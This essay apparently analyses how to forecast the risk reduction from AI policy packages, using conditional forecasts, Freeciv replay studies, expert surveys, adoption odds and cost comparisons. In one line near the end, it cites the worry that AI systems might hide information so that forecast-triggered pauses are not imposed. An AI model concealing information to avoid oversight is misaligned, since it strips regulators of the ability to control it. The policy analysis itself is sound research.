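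Random decisions would solve this. A comment in the discussion of *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* suggests rolling a 20-sided die. On 1 to 19, the traders get their money back and the decision maker chooses normally. On 20, the decision maker chooses at random and the bets count. Traders can then profit only by forecasting what follows a random choice, and a random choice reveals nothing about the world. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the option with the best forecast may not reward honest forecasts, but a random rule can, even one that heavily favors the better option, provided that every option has some chance of being chosen.

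No legislature will choose an AI law by lottery, and a forecaster cannot make it do so. The same discussion points out that the scheme works only for decision makers who agree to it. A survey can still ask people to imagine that a lottery put the law into force on a given date. Nobody could score the answers, but the wording would remove the reason to infer that an incident led to the law. The question should also say that officials enforce the law as seriously as if Congress had chosen it, or forecasters may picture a rule that nobody supports.

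In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, a reply to dynomight, Hanson also suggests announcing the timing of a decision just before making it, so that traders need not worry that it will depend on future information. For an AI law, this favors forecasts made just before a close vote. By then, everyone knows whether there has been an incident, and the result may depend on a few undecided senators. A question about a law passed at any time before 2030 leaves years for shocks that could cause both the law and the catastrophe.

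### Replaying a strategy game

Researchers can check a causal forecast about a computer game by rerunning the game, which they cannot do with history. Alexander reported in November 2026 that the Forecasting Research Institute was using Freeciv for this purpose. A researcher can load a saved game, change one thing, and compare what happens with and without the change.

In a pilot from June 2026, Lee and colleagues copied saved games and either changed one civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury. Nine AI models forecast later events, first without knowing about the change and then with that knowledge. For every model and both changes, the informed forecasts were closer on average to what happened in the altered games. The average gain on the researchers' scale ranged from 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

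The forecasts could improve and still be inaccurate. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary questions and 0.165 on questions with an "if" that changed nothing. When the condition was the change to a republic, its score rose to 0.360, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model was reacting to the change itself, not just to the word "if". This result is consistent with the improvement if forecasts that ignored the change would have scored even worse in the altered games.

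The most relevant test would compare a republic that a civilization forms on its own with one that a researcher creates. A civilization normally has to discover the necessary technology first, so those that become republics on their own may already differ from the others before the change. The design includes both kinds of question, but the June release has only the researcher-made changes, so it cannot show whether AI models' forecasts distinguish between observing a policy and imposing it.

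Freeciv could also be used to test a package. A researcher could run four versions of each game, with the republic, the gold, both or neither, and measure the interaction directly. But the game has fixed rules and simple computer opponents, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at forecasting it may not carry over to adversaries who adapt. Alexander defends using the game on the more modest grounds that the gap between a model's ordinary and causal forecasts might be similar in the game and in reality, even though reality is harder to forecast.

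### Scenario wording

The answer to a causal question can still be misleading if the policies change between scenarios. For example, in a summary of the study of AI-enabled epidemics by Williams and colleagues, risk falls to 0.4% if AI companies take measures against jailbreaking and the law requires screening of DNA orders. Later in the same summary, the AI part of the package also requires frontier models to have closed weights. A reader who saw only the shorter description would credit the reduction to a weaker package.

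The shorter description also combines an action with a legal duty. In it, AI companies *implement* their safeguards, but DNA companies are only *required* to screen. A forecaster could reasonably assume full compliance with the safeguards and partial compliance with the screening rule. A comparison with single measures needs the same compliance assumption for each policy, whether the policy appears alone or in the package.

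Forecasters can easily overlook enforcement, because one policy in a package may provide the means to enforce another. In an invented example, the baseline risk is 6%, and a forecaster expects a slowdown alone to remove 15% of it, because no agency would enforce the slowdown and many developers would cheat. She expects authorization alone to remove 20%. In the package, she assumes that the new licensing agency would also enforce the slowdown, which would then remove 30%. The package's risk is 6% × 0.70 × 0.80 = 3.36%, below the independence benchmark of 4.08%.

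Whether that interaction is real depends on whether Congress would give a slowdown its own regulator if it passed the slowdown alone. If it would not, the package supplies a regulator that the single measure lacks. If it would, the fair comparison is with an enforced slowdown, which has a risk of 4.2%. The benchmark then falls to 3.36% and the interaction disappears.

Researchers can reduce such problems by writing one description of each policy and copying it word for word into every scenario. The description should name the agency, its budget, the penalties, the developers covered and the starting date. Researchers can also check what forecasters understood. In the Freeciv study, Lee and colleagues asked AI models about facts already in the report to check that bad forecasts did not come from misreading. A policy survey could likewise ask what share of developers the forecaster expects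 to comply in each scenario.

A forecast can be misreported even when everyone understands the question. In its first report on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what share of the panel would, in December 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the closest match to reality. Someone certain that 23% would choose it and the rest would choose slower scenarios would answer 23%, even if they thought it had almost no chance of being the most popular choice. Readers pointed out the mistake, and the institute corrected the wording. An analyst who used the 23% to weight the risks under slow and rapid progress would have treated a vote share as a probability.

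### Judging a package and its parts

People's estimates also depend on how much detail a description contains. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, published in 1994, holds that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If *s*(*A*) is the strength of the evidence that description *A* brings to mind, the judged probability of *A* against its alternative *B* is

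*s*(*A*) / [*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)].

Breaking a description into parts usually raises the probability people give it, because it reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people gave an average probability of 58% that a random death was from natural causes. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%.

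A similar effect could distort policy comparisons in two ways. Forecasters who estimate each policy's reduction separately may give figures that add up to too much, as happened with the causes of death. If they then judge the package under a brief label, such as "comprehensive AI regulation", its parts will appear to overlap. A long list of measures could instead make the package seem more effective by bringing more reasons for safety to mind. If catastrophe has a support of 6 and safety has 94, the judged risk is 6%. A more detailed description that raised the support for safety to 144 would lower the judged risk to 4%, even if it added no new policy. These are predictions from the theory, which Tversky and Koehler did not test on AI laws.

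*Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports how superforecasters judged the six steps of philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Their median probabilities, with each step assuming the earlier ones, were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. Multiplying these gives about 0.2%, but the group's overall estimate for the same outcome was 1%.

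Part of the fivefold gap may arise because the product of the medians need not equal the median of the forecasters' own products. The project also asked the forecasters whether they might have failed to fully account for the earlier steps. Someone judging the fifth step should imagine a world where the first four have already happened, which is more dangerous than ours. Packages pose the same difficulty, because a forecaster estimating what authorization adds to a slowdown has to consider only the dangers that the slowdown would fail to stop. A fivefold difference between two ways of asking would hide most of the interactions between policies that a study could hope to find.

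### The objection that the numbers are too unreliable

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that policymakers should not use these probabilities at all, because forecasters have no sound way to produce them. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. There is no comparable theory for AI, so forecasters have only personal judgment to rely on.

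Forecasters' judgments of the risk from AI differ widely. In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The top quarter of the experts gave at least 12%, and the bottom quarter of the superforecasters gave almost zero.

Ordinary questions barely test how people judge rare events, so a good track record does not settle who is right about them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who is identical except that they never give a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, showing reliably that the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic scoring rule and about a trillion with Brier scores.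 Yet the difference between 1% and one in a million could decide whether a costly law is worthwhile.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of legitimacy. They argue that governments that restrict what people do owe them an explanation, and that "forecasters feel that the risk is 5%" is a poor one. They therefore prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and they oppose restricting AI development. They do not object to forecasting as research, or to forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build up a relevant record.

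Forecasters reply that decisions about AI depend on beliefs about risk in any case. Stating those beliefs as numbers exposes disagreements and makes some of them testable. A reader commenting under the essay adds that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in either of their claims that restricting AI development is unnecessary and that it would increase the danger.

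Simulations partly solve the problem of testing forecasts of rare events. The trillion forecasts are needed because each real event happens only once. If researchers replay a simulated world 1,000 times, an event with a probability of 0.1% occurs about once and an event with a probability of 1% about ten times, so they can soon identify a forecaster who never goes below 1%. Lee and colleagues give an example from the strategy game Freeciv of an error that many simulated outcomes can expose. In the longest-range forecasts, about half of the civilizations' treasuries ended up below a level that AI models had forecast only one in ten would fall below. But accurate forecasts in a strategy game would not prove that a forecaster is accurate about AI catastrophes.

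Choosing the most capable models may not help either. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable language models made worse forecasts when a quantity was growing faster than linearly and might suddenly change course. AI progress could behave that way, and AIRO selects its models by general capability.

Another comment on the essay argues that AI risk, unlike asteroid risk, has no natural baseline. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid if nobody acts, because its path does not depend on human plans. AI companies, however, make their products controllable partly so that they will sell. A forecaster who imagines a world "without safety measures" therefore has to decide how much of this ordinary engineering to remove, and the estimated effect of every policy depends on that decision.

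### Whether ratios are more reliable than levels

A common defense of policy forecasts is that relative reductions may be reasonable even when the risk levels are not, because an error that multiplies every risk by the same factor cancels out. In the 2022 tournament, the risk estimates of the median AI expert and the median superforecaster differed by a factor of eight, but both could believe that a law would remove a third of the risk. They would then disagree about the reduction in percentage points (1 versus 0.13) but agree on which of two packages was better.

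No study has directly tested whether an AI policy reduces risk by the same proportion for forecasters with different estimates of total risk, and there are reasons to doubt that it does. Such forecasters often worry about different dangers. Suppose one attributes 80% of the risk to loss of control inside AI companies and 20% to public misuse, while another reverses those shares. If authorization halves the risk from misuse and does nothing else, it removes 10% of the first forecaster's total risk and 40% of the second's.

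The epidemic study also suggests that the relative reduction varies with the size of the initial risk. Forecasters expected the two safeguards to bring the risk back close to the baseline whether AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make influenza virus. If the smaller capability had raised the risk to 0.8% instead of 1.25%, a return to 0.4% would be a relative reduction of 50% instead of 68%. Forecasters may have been estimating how close to the baseline the safeguards would bring the risk, which does not imply that the safeguards remove a fixed share of any risk.

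A ratio from the same study also failed to match a forecast made after its condition came true. The median expert expected risk to rise fivefold if AI matched top virologists, but after AI had done so, a different panel's forecast was no higher than the original baseline. The change of panel could explain some of the difference, but the result does not support the idea that ratios are the reliable part of a forecast.

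Taking a ratio does not remove selection either. In the slowdown example, the conditional forecasts have a ratio of 9.5 to 4.4, which suggests that the slowdown doubles the risk, when it actually cuts the risk by a third. A ratio is more useful when both forecasts assume the same background conditions. In the alarm example, the package leaves three quarters as much risk as the slowdown alone, both in worlds with an incident and in worlds without one. A forecaster who compares the two policies separately in each kind of world will get that ratio right even if she badly misjudges how often incidents happen.

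## The chance of adoption and the cost of a package

A forecaster can estimate a policy's causal effect correctly without knowing whether any government will adopt it. When the Forecasting Research Institute asks AI models how risk would change if capabilities advanced more slowly, the answers don't include the chance that a law will slow that progress. An advocacy group choosing what to campaign for needs estimates of both a policy's effect and its chance of adoption.

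Suppose a package would halve the risk of catastrophe but has a 5% chance of adoption, while a single measure would cut the risk by 15% and has a 40% chance. Multiplying each effect by its chance of adoption gives an expected relative reduction in risk of 2.5% for the package and 6% for the single measure. The package would need a 12% chance of adoption to match the single measure.

This comparison suits an observer who can't influence the outcome. A senator with the deciding vote on the package should count the full 50%, because that vote makes adoption certain. A campaigner should ask how much the campaign would change each chance. Suppose the same money would raise the package's chance from 5% to 8%, or the single measure's from 40% to 45%. The expected reduction in risk would be 1.5% if the money went to the package and 0.75% if it went to the single measure. The package would then be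 the better use of the money, even though it is much less likely to pass.

### When multiplying misleads

Multiplying a policy's average effect by its chance of adoption assumes that governments are equally likely to adopt it in dangerous and safe worlds. In the earlier example, where a slowdown usually follows a serious incident, governments adopt the slowdown in 16% of worlds, and it would remove 2 points of risk on average if every world had it, so multiplying gives an expected reduction of 0.32 points. But the slowdown removes 6 points in the 12% of worlds that have both an incident and a slowdown, and 1 point in the 4% that have a slowdown without an incident. The correct figure is therefore 0.76 points, more than twice as high.

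Passing one law can also change the chance of passing another. The single measure might create an agency with trained staff, which would make a larger law easier to write and enforce. If passing it raised the chance of the full package from zero to 20%, the expected risk reduction from starting with the single measure would be 0.4 × (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 15%) = 8.8%, instead of 6%.

A weak law might instead use up political support, because legislators who have passed it may consider the subject closed. If the package would have a 40% chance of passing after the next serious accident, but no chance once the weak law was in place, waiting for the package would give an expected risk reduction of 20%, compared with 15% for passing the weak law now. Waiting is risky, though, because the next serious accident could be the catastrophe the package is meant to prevent.

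Asking for a package can also produce a smaller law. If a campaign for the package has a 5% chance of winning all of it and a 50% chance of a compromise on the single measure, its expected reduction in risk is 2.5% + 7.5% = 10%. This is better than the 6% expected from a campaign that asks only for the single measure and has a 40% chance of getting it.

### A forecast of both adoption and effect

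*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports forecasts from a 2023 workshop held by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute. The workshop mostly considered one policy at a time, but it also produced forecasts for a pair of policies, with the odds of adoption. The outcome being forecast was a step toward catastrophe in which AI agents recursively improve the software around their language model. One policy would stop models from calling themselves through an API, the interface that lets programs send requests to a model. The other, an export control, would bar anyone in the United States from publishing a model above a stated level of power.

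| Policies in force | Chance of adoption by 2027 | Chance of self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| No API restrictions | 93% | 90% |
| API restrictions, with or without export controls | 7% | 67% |
| Both policies | 5% | 60% |

Weighted by the chance of adoption, API restrictions appear to remove slightly more risk than the package of API restrictions and export controls, but nearly all of that reduction comes from worlds that have both policies. API restrictions remove 23 points with a 7% chance, or 1.6 points in expectation, while the package removes 30 points with a 5% chance, or 1.5. Five sevenths of the worlds with API restrictions also have export controls. For the average risk across all worlds with API restrictions to be 67%, the risk under API restrictions alone must be about 84.5%. The restrictions would then remove only 5.5 points by themselves, in the 2% of worlds that have them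 without export controls.

Aldred also gives a 90% chance of self-improvement if the government adopts "just one or none" of the two policies. This is consistent with the 67% because in almost all of those cases the government adopts neither.

The 84.5% is fragile because so few people answered each question. If the chance of both policies had been 4% instead of 5%, the same calculation would give 76%. The participants also thought the US was more likely to limit training compute by 2025 if a moderate AI catastrophe came first (30%) than if it did not (10%). A moderate catastrophe only had to be bad enough for a senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to publicly express concern.

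### What would work and what could pass

Experts rank the same measures very differently depending on whether researchers ask what would work or what could pass. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts what would work. The experts rated 27 measures against four kinds of risk, assuming that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it. They also picked their preferred combinations of ten measures.

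Three measures each appeared in more than 40% of those combinations: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information (which 70% to 91% of experts considered effective, depending on the risk), risk assessments before deployment (70% to 86%), and outside audits before deployment (62% to 87%). Between 51% and 78% of experts considered it effective to set thresholds that would trigger an immediate halt to development or deployment, the closest of the leading measures to a slowdown.

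These results show which measures experts like to include in a package, but not which package would work best. If 45% of experts chose one kind of audit and a different 45% chose a similar kind, both audits could top the list even though no expert chose both. The study's eight priority measures do include two related ones, outside audits of models and outside assessment of how companies test them.

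The RAND Corporation ran a Delphi study closer to the second question. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports the views of 24 US-based experts on 11 categories of legal and policy measures. The experts answered in three rounds in January and February 2025, more than a year before RAND published the results. They considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising. They considered mandatory audits, government restrictions on particular actors and mandatory safety standards the least promising.

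Outside audits therefore ranked near the top in one study and near the bottom in the other. The studies used different panels and also asked different questions. Uuk and colleagues told their experts to assume a well-enforced law, while Romanosky and colleagues asked how desirable and how feasible each category was. An expert could believe, without contradiction, that audits would greatly reduce risk and that Congress would never require them.

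Neither study gives numbers that can be used in the adoption-weighted comparison, because a desirability rating can reflect cost or fairness as well as safety, and a feasibility rating is not a probability. The RAND experts judged comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years, and they became more skeptical about the feasibility of most categories over the rounds. They evaluated the categories separately, so the study does not show whether they would have found a package more or less promising than its parts.

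*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 29 European experts, who considered the more desirable policies, such as giving citizens a larger role, less probable and less feasible. The experts also agreed that the success of European AI rules would depend more on enforcement than on technical detail or scope. The chance of enforcement is therefore a third factor in the multiplication. If an agency has an even chance of enforcing the package in the opening example, the expected reduction falls from 2.5% to 1.25%.

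At the other extreme, RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government’s Regulatory Toolkit* identifies steps that businesses and civil society groups could take under existing legal and market conditions. A step that removed only 3% of the risk but had a 90% chance of being taken would reduce the risk by an expected 2.7%, slightly more than the package with the 5% chance.

### The odds of new restrictions

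American politics has changed since the RAND experts answered, but Congress was slow to act on AI in 2026. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). President Trump still opposed regulation (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*). Senate talks on a duty of care and a power to block unsafe models had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

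The prospects for adoption had changed by early December. Democrats will take control of Congress in January. None of the three main bills overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. They add that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. The White House has also set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, through an agreement with the companies rather than a new law. Government-mandated outside audits were among the RAND panel's least promising ideas.

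Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that any bill must also survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer. The need for so many votes gives legislators a reason to drop the parts of a package that lose the most votes, whatever their effect on risk.

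In Wave 9 of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release because of safety concerns by 2030. Such a restriction is easier to achieve than a law. The experts' median was 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed to powers that the European Union's AI Act would give regulators from August 2026. Those who expected a later one argued that companies' voluntary restraint takes the place of government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may release it.

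The 50% would be too high as an estimate of the chance that Congress adopts pre-release authorization, because a single order against one model in Europe would count, even though it would not create a general approval rule. But the definition excludes restrictions on models already released, such as the US government's suspension of foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 two days after the survey closed.

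The betting site Polymarket has a market on a broader set of laws, *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, which pays out if a federal law includes at least one of several provisions, such as a ban on releasing certain AI systems or a limit on how developers train them. In mid-May, traders put the chance at 28%. If they had expected that chance to be spread evenly over the rest of the year, it would have shrunk to about 4% by December 5, with no law passed. Since one provision is enough, even the May price was an estimate of the chance of something much less demanding than a package.

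State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). That gives a rough base rate of about one in eight. But the bills covered everything from deepfakes to biased decisions, and a bill restricting the most powerful companies in the industry is probably less likely to pass.

### Two California bills

California's legislature passed a stronger package, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and a weaker one, SB 53, which he signed in 2025. Between the veto and the signing, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts at Newsom's request, presented its principles as a package for lawmakers to draw on.

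SB 53 kept the kind of disclosure that the RAND panel favored and left out the mandatory audits, which the panel did not favor. It was the weaker bill, but it has done better so far because SB 1047 never became law and so removed no risk. In advance, the better choice depended on both how much risk each bill would remove and how likely it was to become law. If SB 1047 would have removed five times as much risk as SB 53, it would have been the better choice as long as its chance of becoming law was more than a fifth of SB 53's.

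SB 1047 and SB 53 may not have been alternatives. The defeat of SB 1047 could have made SB 53 look moderate, and SB 53 would then be an example of a failed package being reduced to a smaller law. SB 53 also hasn't ended the debate, since Newsom has now asked for advice on independent verification and shutdown powers, two ideas from the vetoed bill. But he asked only after the Hugging Face break-in, which may have revived those ideas independently of SB 53.

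### Public support for a bundle

A poll on one policy is weak evidence about support for a package. Hashim and colleagues report that voters in a poll by their newsletter, Transformer, want the next president to back an AI slowdown. Those voters might like the slowdown more, or less, if it came with liability and an approval rule.

Support for a package can vary widely even when support for each part is known. If 70% of voters support each of the three policies, and their views on one are unrelated to their views on the others, then 34% support all three (0.7³) and 97% support at least one (1 − 0.3³). Support for the package would be 34% if voters reject any package with a part they dislike, and 97% if they accept any package with a part they like. A survey experiment can measure where support falls between these limits by randomly assigning some people to judge the package and others to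 judge each part. The result would depend on which policies are in the package. Adding a measure that addresses an objection to another, such as help for small companies with compliance costs, should raise support more than adding a second restriction would.

### What the measures cost

The main drawback of a slowdown is that it delays whatever good AI would do. Londono warns in a Washington Examiner column that rigid rules could stifle the technology before people fully understand its benefits. *Radical Optionality* describes the comparison critics often have in mind, which is with nuclear power. Regulation arguably made nuclear plants too expensive to compete, and air pollution from other fuels has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people whom cheap nuclear power would have saved. On this view, excessive caution also leads to deaths, but they are harder to trace to a decision.

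Authorization mostly adds compliance costs, such as testing, paperwork and waiting for a decision. In testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, Thierer argued that state AI rules modeled on Europe's could be even more costly and confusing than the originals. His argument is mainly against having many different sets of rules. A single federal package could reduce that cost if it replaced state laws, but the three main bills would leave stronger state laws in place, adding another set of rules. Under liability, companies pay for lawyers and insurance and may avoid useful products that could get them sued.

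Critics also expect American companies to lose ground to foreign rivals. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat, wrote that slowing innovation will "ensure that China writes the rules for the next century" (Liccardo, in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation*). R Street's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) similarly argues that state rules would make it harder to compete with China. An analyst should not count this effect twice. If a forecaster has already raised the estimated risk under a slowdown because development would move to China, the analyst should add only the economic and military losses.

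Supporters reply that the benefits of some regulation make up for its burdens. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, argue that many Americans distrust AI and that only swift action by Congress can restore trust and let the technology flourish. If they are right, a law could bring some of AI's benefits sooner. But they present their proposal as an alternative to strict approval before release, so their argument supports a moderate federal law more than the MONITOR Act.

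A package of policies can cost less than its parts do separately, even when the parts overlap in the risk they remove. If a slowdown already holds a model back for 60 days, a 45-day approval review during that time causes no further delay. One agency can also enforce both rules with the same inspectors.

### Risk removed per unit of cost

Ranking measures by the risk each removes per unit of cost is simple but misleading. The next table adds invented costs to the earlier invented package, which has a 6% baseline and three policies that work independently. The cheapest measure comes first.

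| Measure added | Further risk removed | Cost | Points removed per $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | 0.30 points | $10 billion | 3.0 |
| Authorization | 1.14 points | $60 billion | 1.9 |
| Slowdown | 1.14 points | $300 billion | 0.38 |

The whole package removes 2.58 points of risk for $370 billion, or 0.7 points per $100 billion. Liability alone removes more than four times as much risk per dollar but leaves a risk of 5.7%. A government that chose the option with the best ratio would adopt only liability and give up nearly nine tenths of the available reduction. It should keep adding measures until the next one would cost more than its risk reduction is worth. The package's average ratio can't be used to decide when to stop, because it is almost twice the slowdown's own ratio.

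Whether the slowdown is worth adding depends heavily on the baseline risk. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 million people, so removing 1.14 points of risk prevents about 9.1 million deaths in expectation. If the slowdown also delayed medical advances and caused 250,000 deaths as a result, it would still be clearly worthwhile. With a baseline of 0.06% and the same relative reductions, it would prevent only 91,000 deaths and do more harm than good. The break-even baseline is about 0.16%. People who agree on the policy's relative effect and on the deaths it would cause could therefore still disagree about adopting it because they assume different baselines.

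Some forecasts already limit the cost of the package. In the second scenario of the Delphi study of 24 risks, the experts assumed "pragmatic mitigations", which MIT Sloan describes as cost-effective and reasonable. They still put five risks above a 10% chance of catastrophe in that scenario, but more expensive measures might bring those risks below 10%.

A government could also lower the cost of a slowdown by imposing it only when danger is high. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that AI models with access to the leading companies' code, training runs and research notes continually forecast specific disasters. A high forecast would trigger a pause, and development would resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period. Developers would also need authorization for training runs and releases whose forecast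 risk exceeded a set level, so the proposal is itself a package.

In the earlier incident example, a slowdown in every world removes 2 points of risk. A slowdown only in the fifth of worlds that have had an incident removes 1.2 points, which is 60% of the benefit for about 20% of the cost. If the forecasts identified only half of the dangerous worlds and wrongly led to a slowdown in a tenth of the safe ones, the policy would remove 0.68 points for 18% of the cost. This still removes nearly twice as much risk per unit of cost as a slowdown everywhere, but it gives up about two thirds of the benefit.

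Abaluck would test the models against human forecasters before relying on them. He thinks companies, or the AI systems themselves, might hide information to avoid a pause. The proposal does not set the threshold, although Abaluck considers a 10% risk of extinction within a year enough for immediate action. Such forecasts can show that a government needs to act but not which policy would help, because each policy's effect depends on its details.
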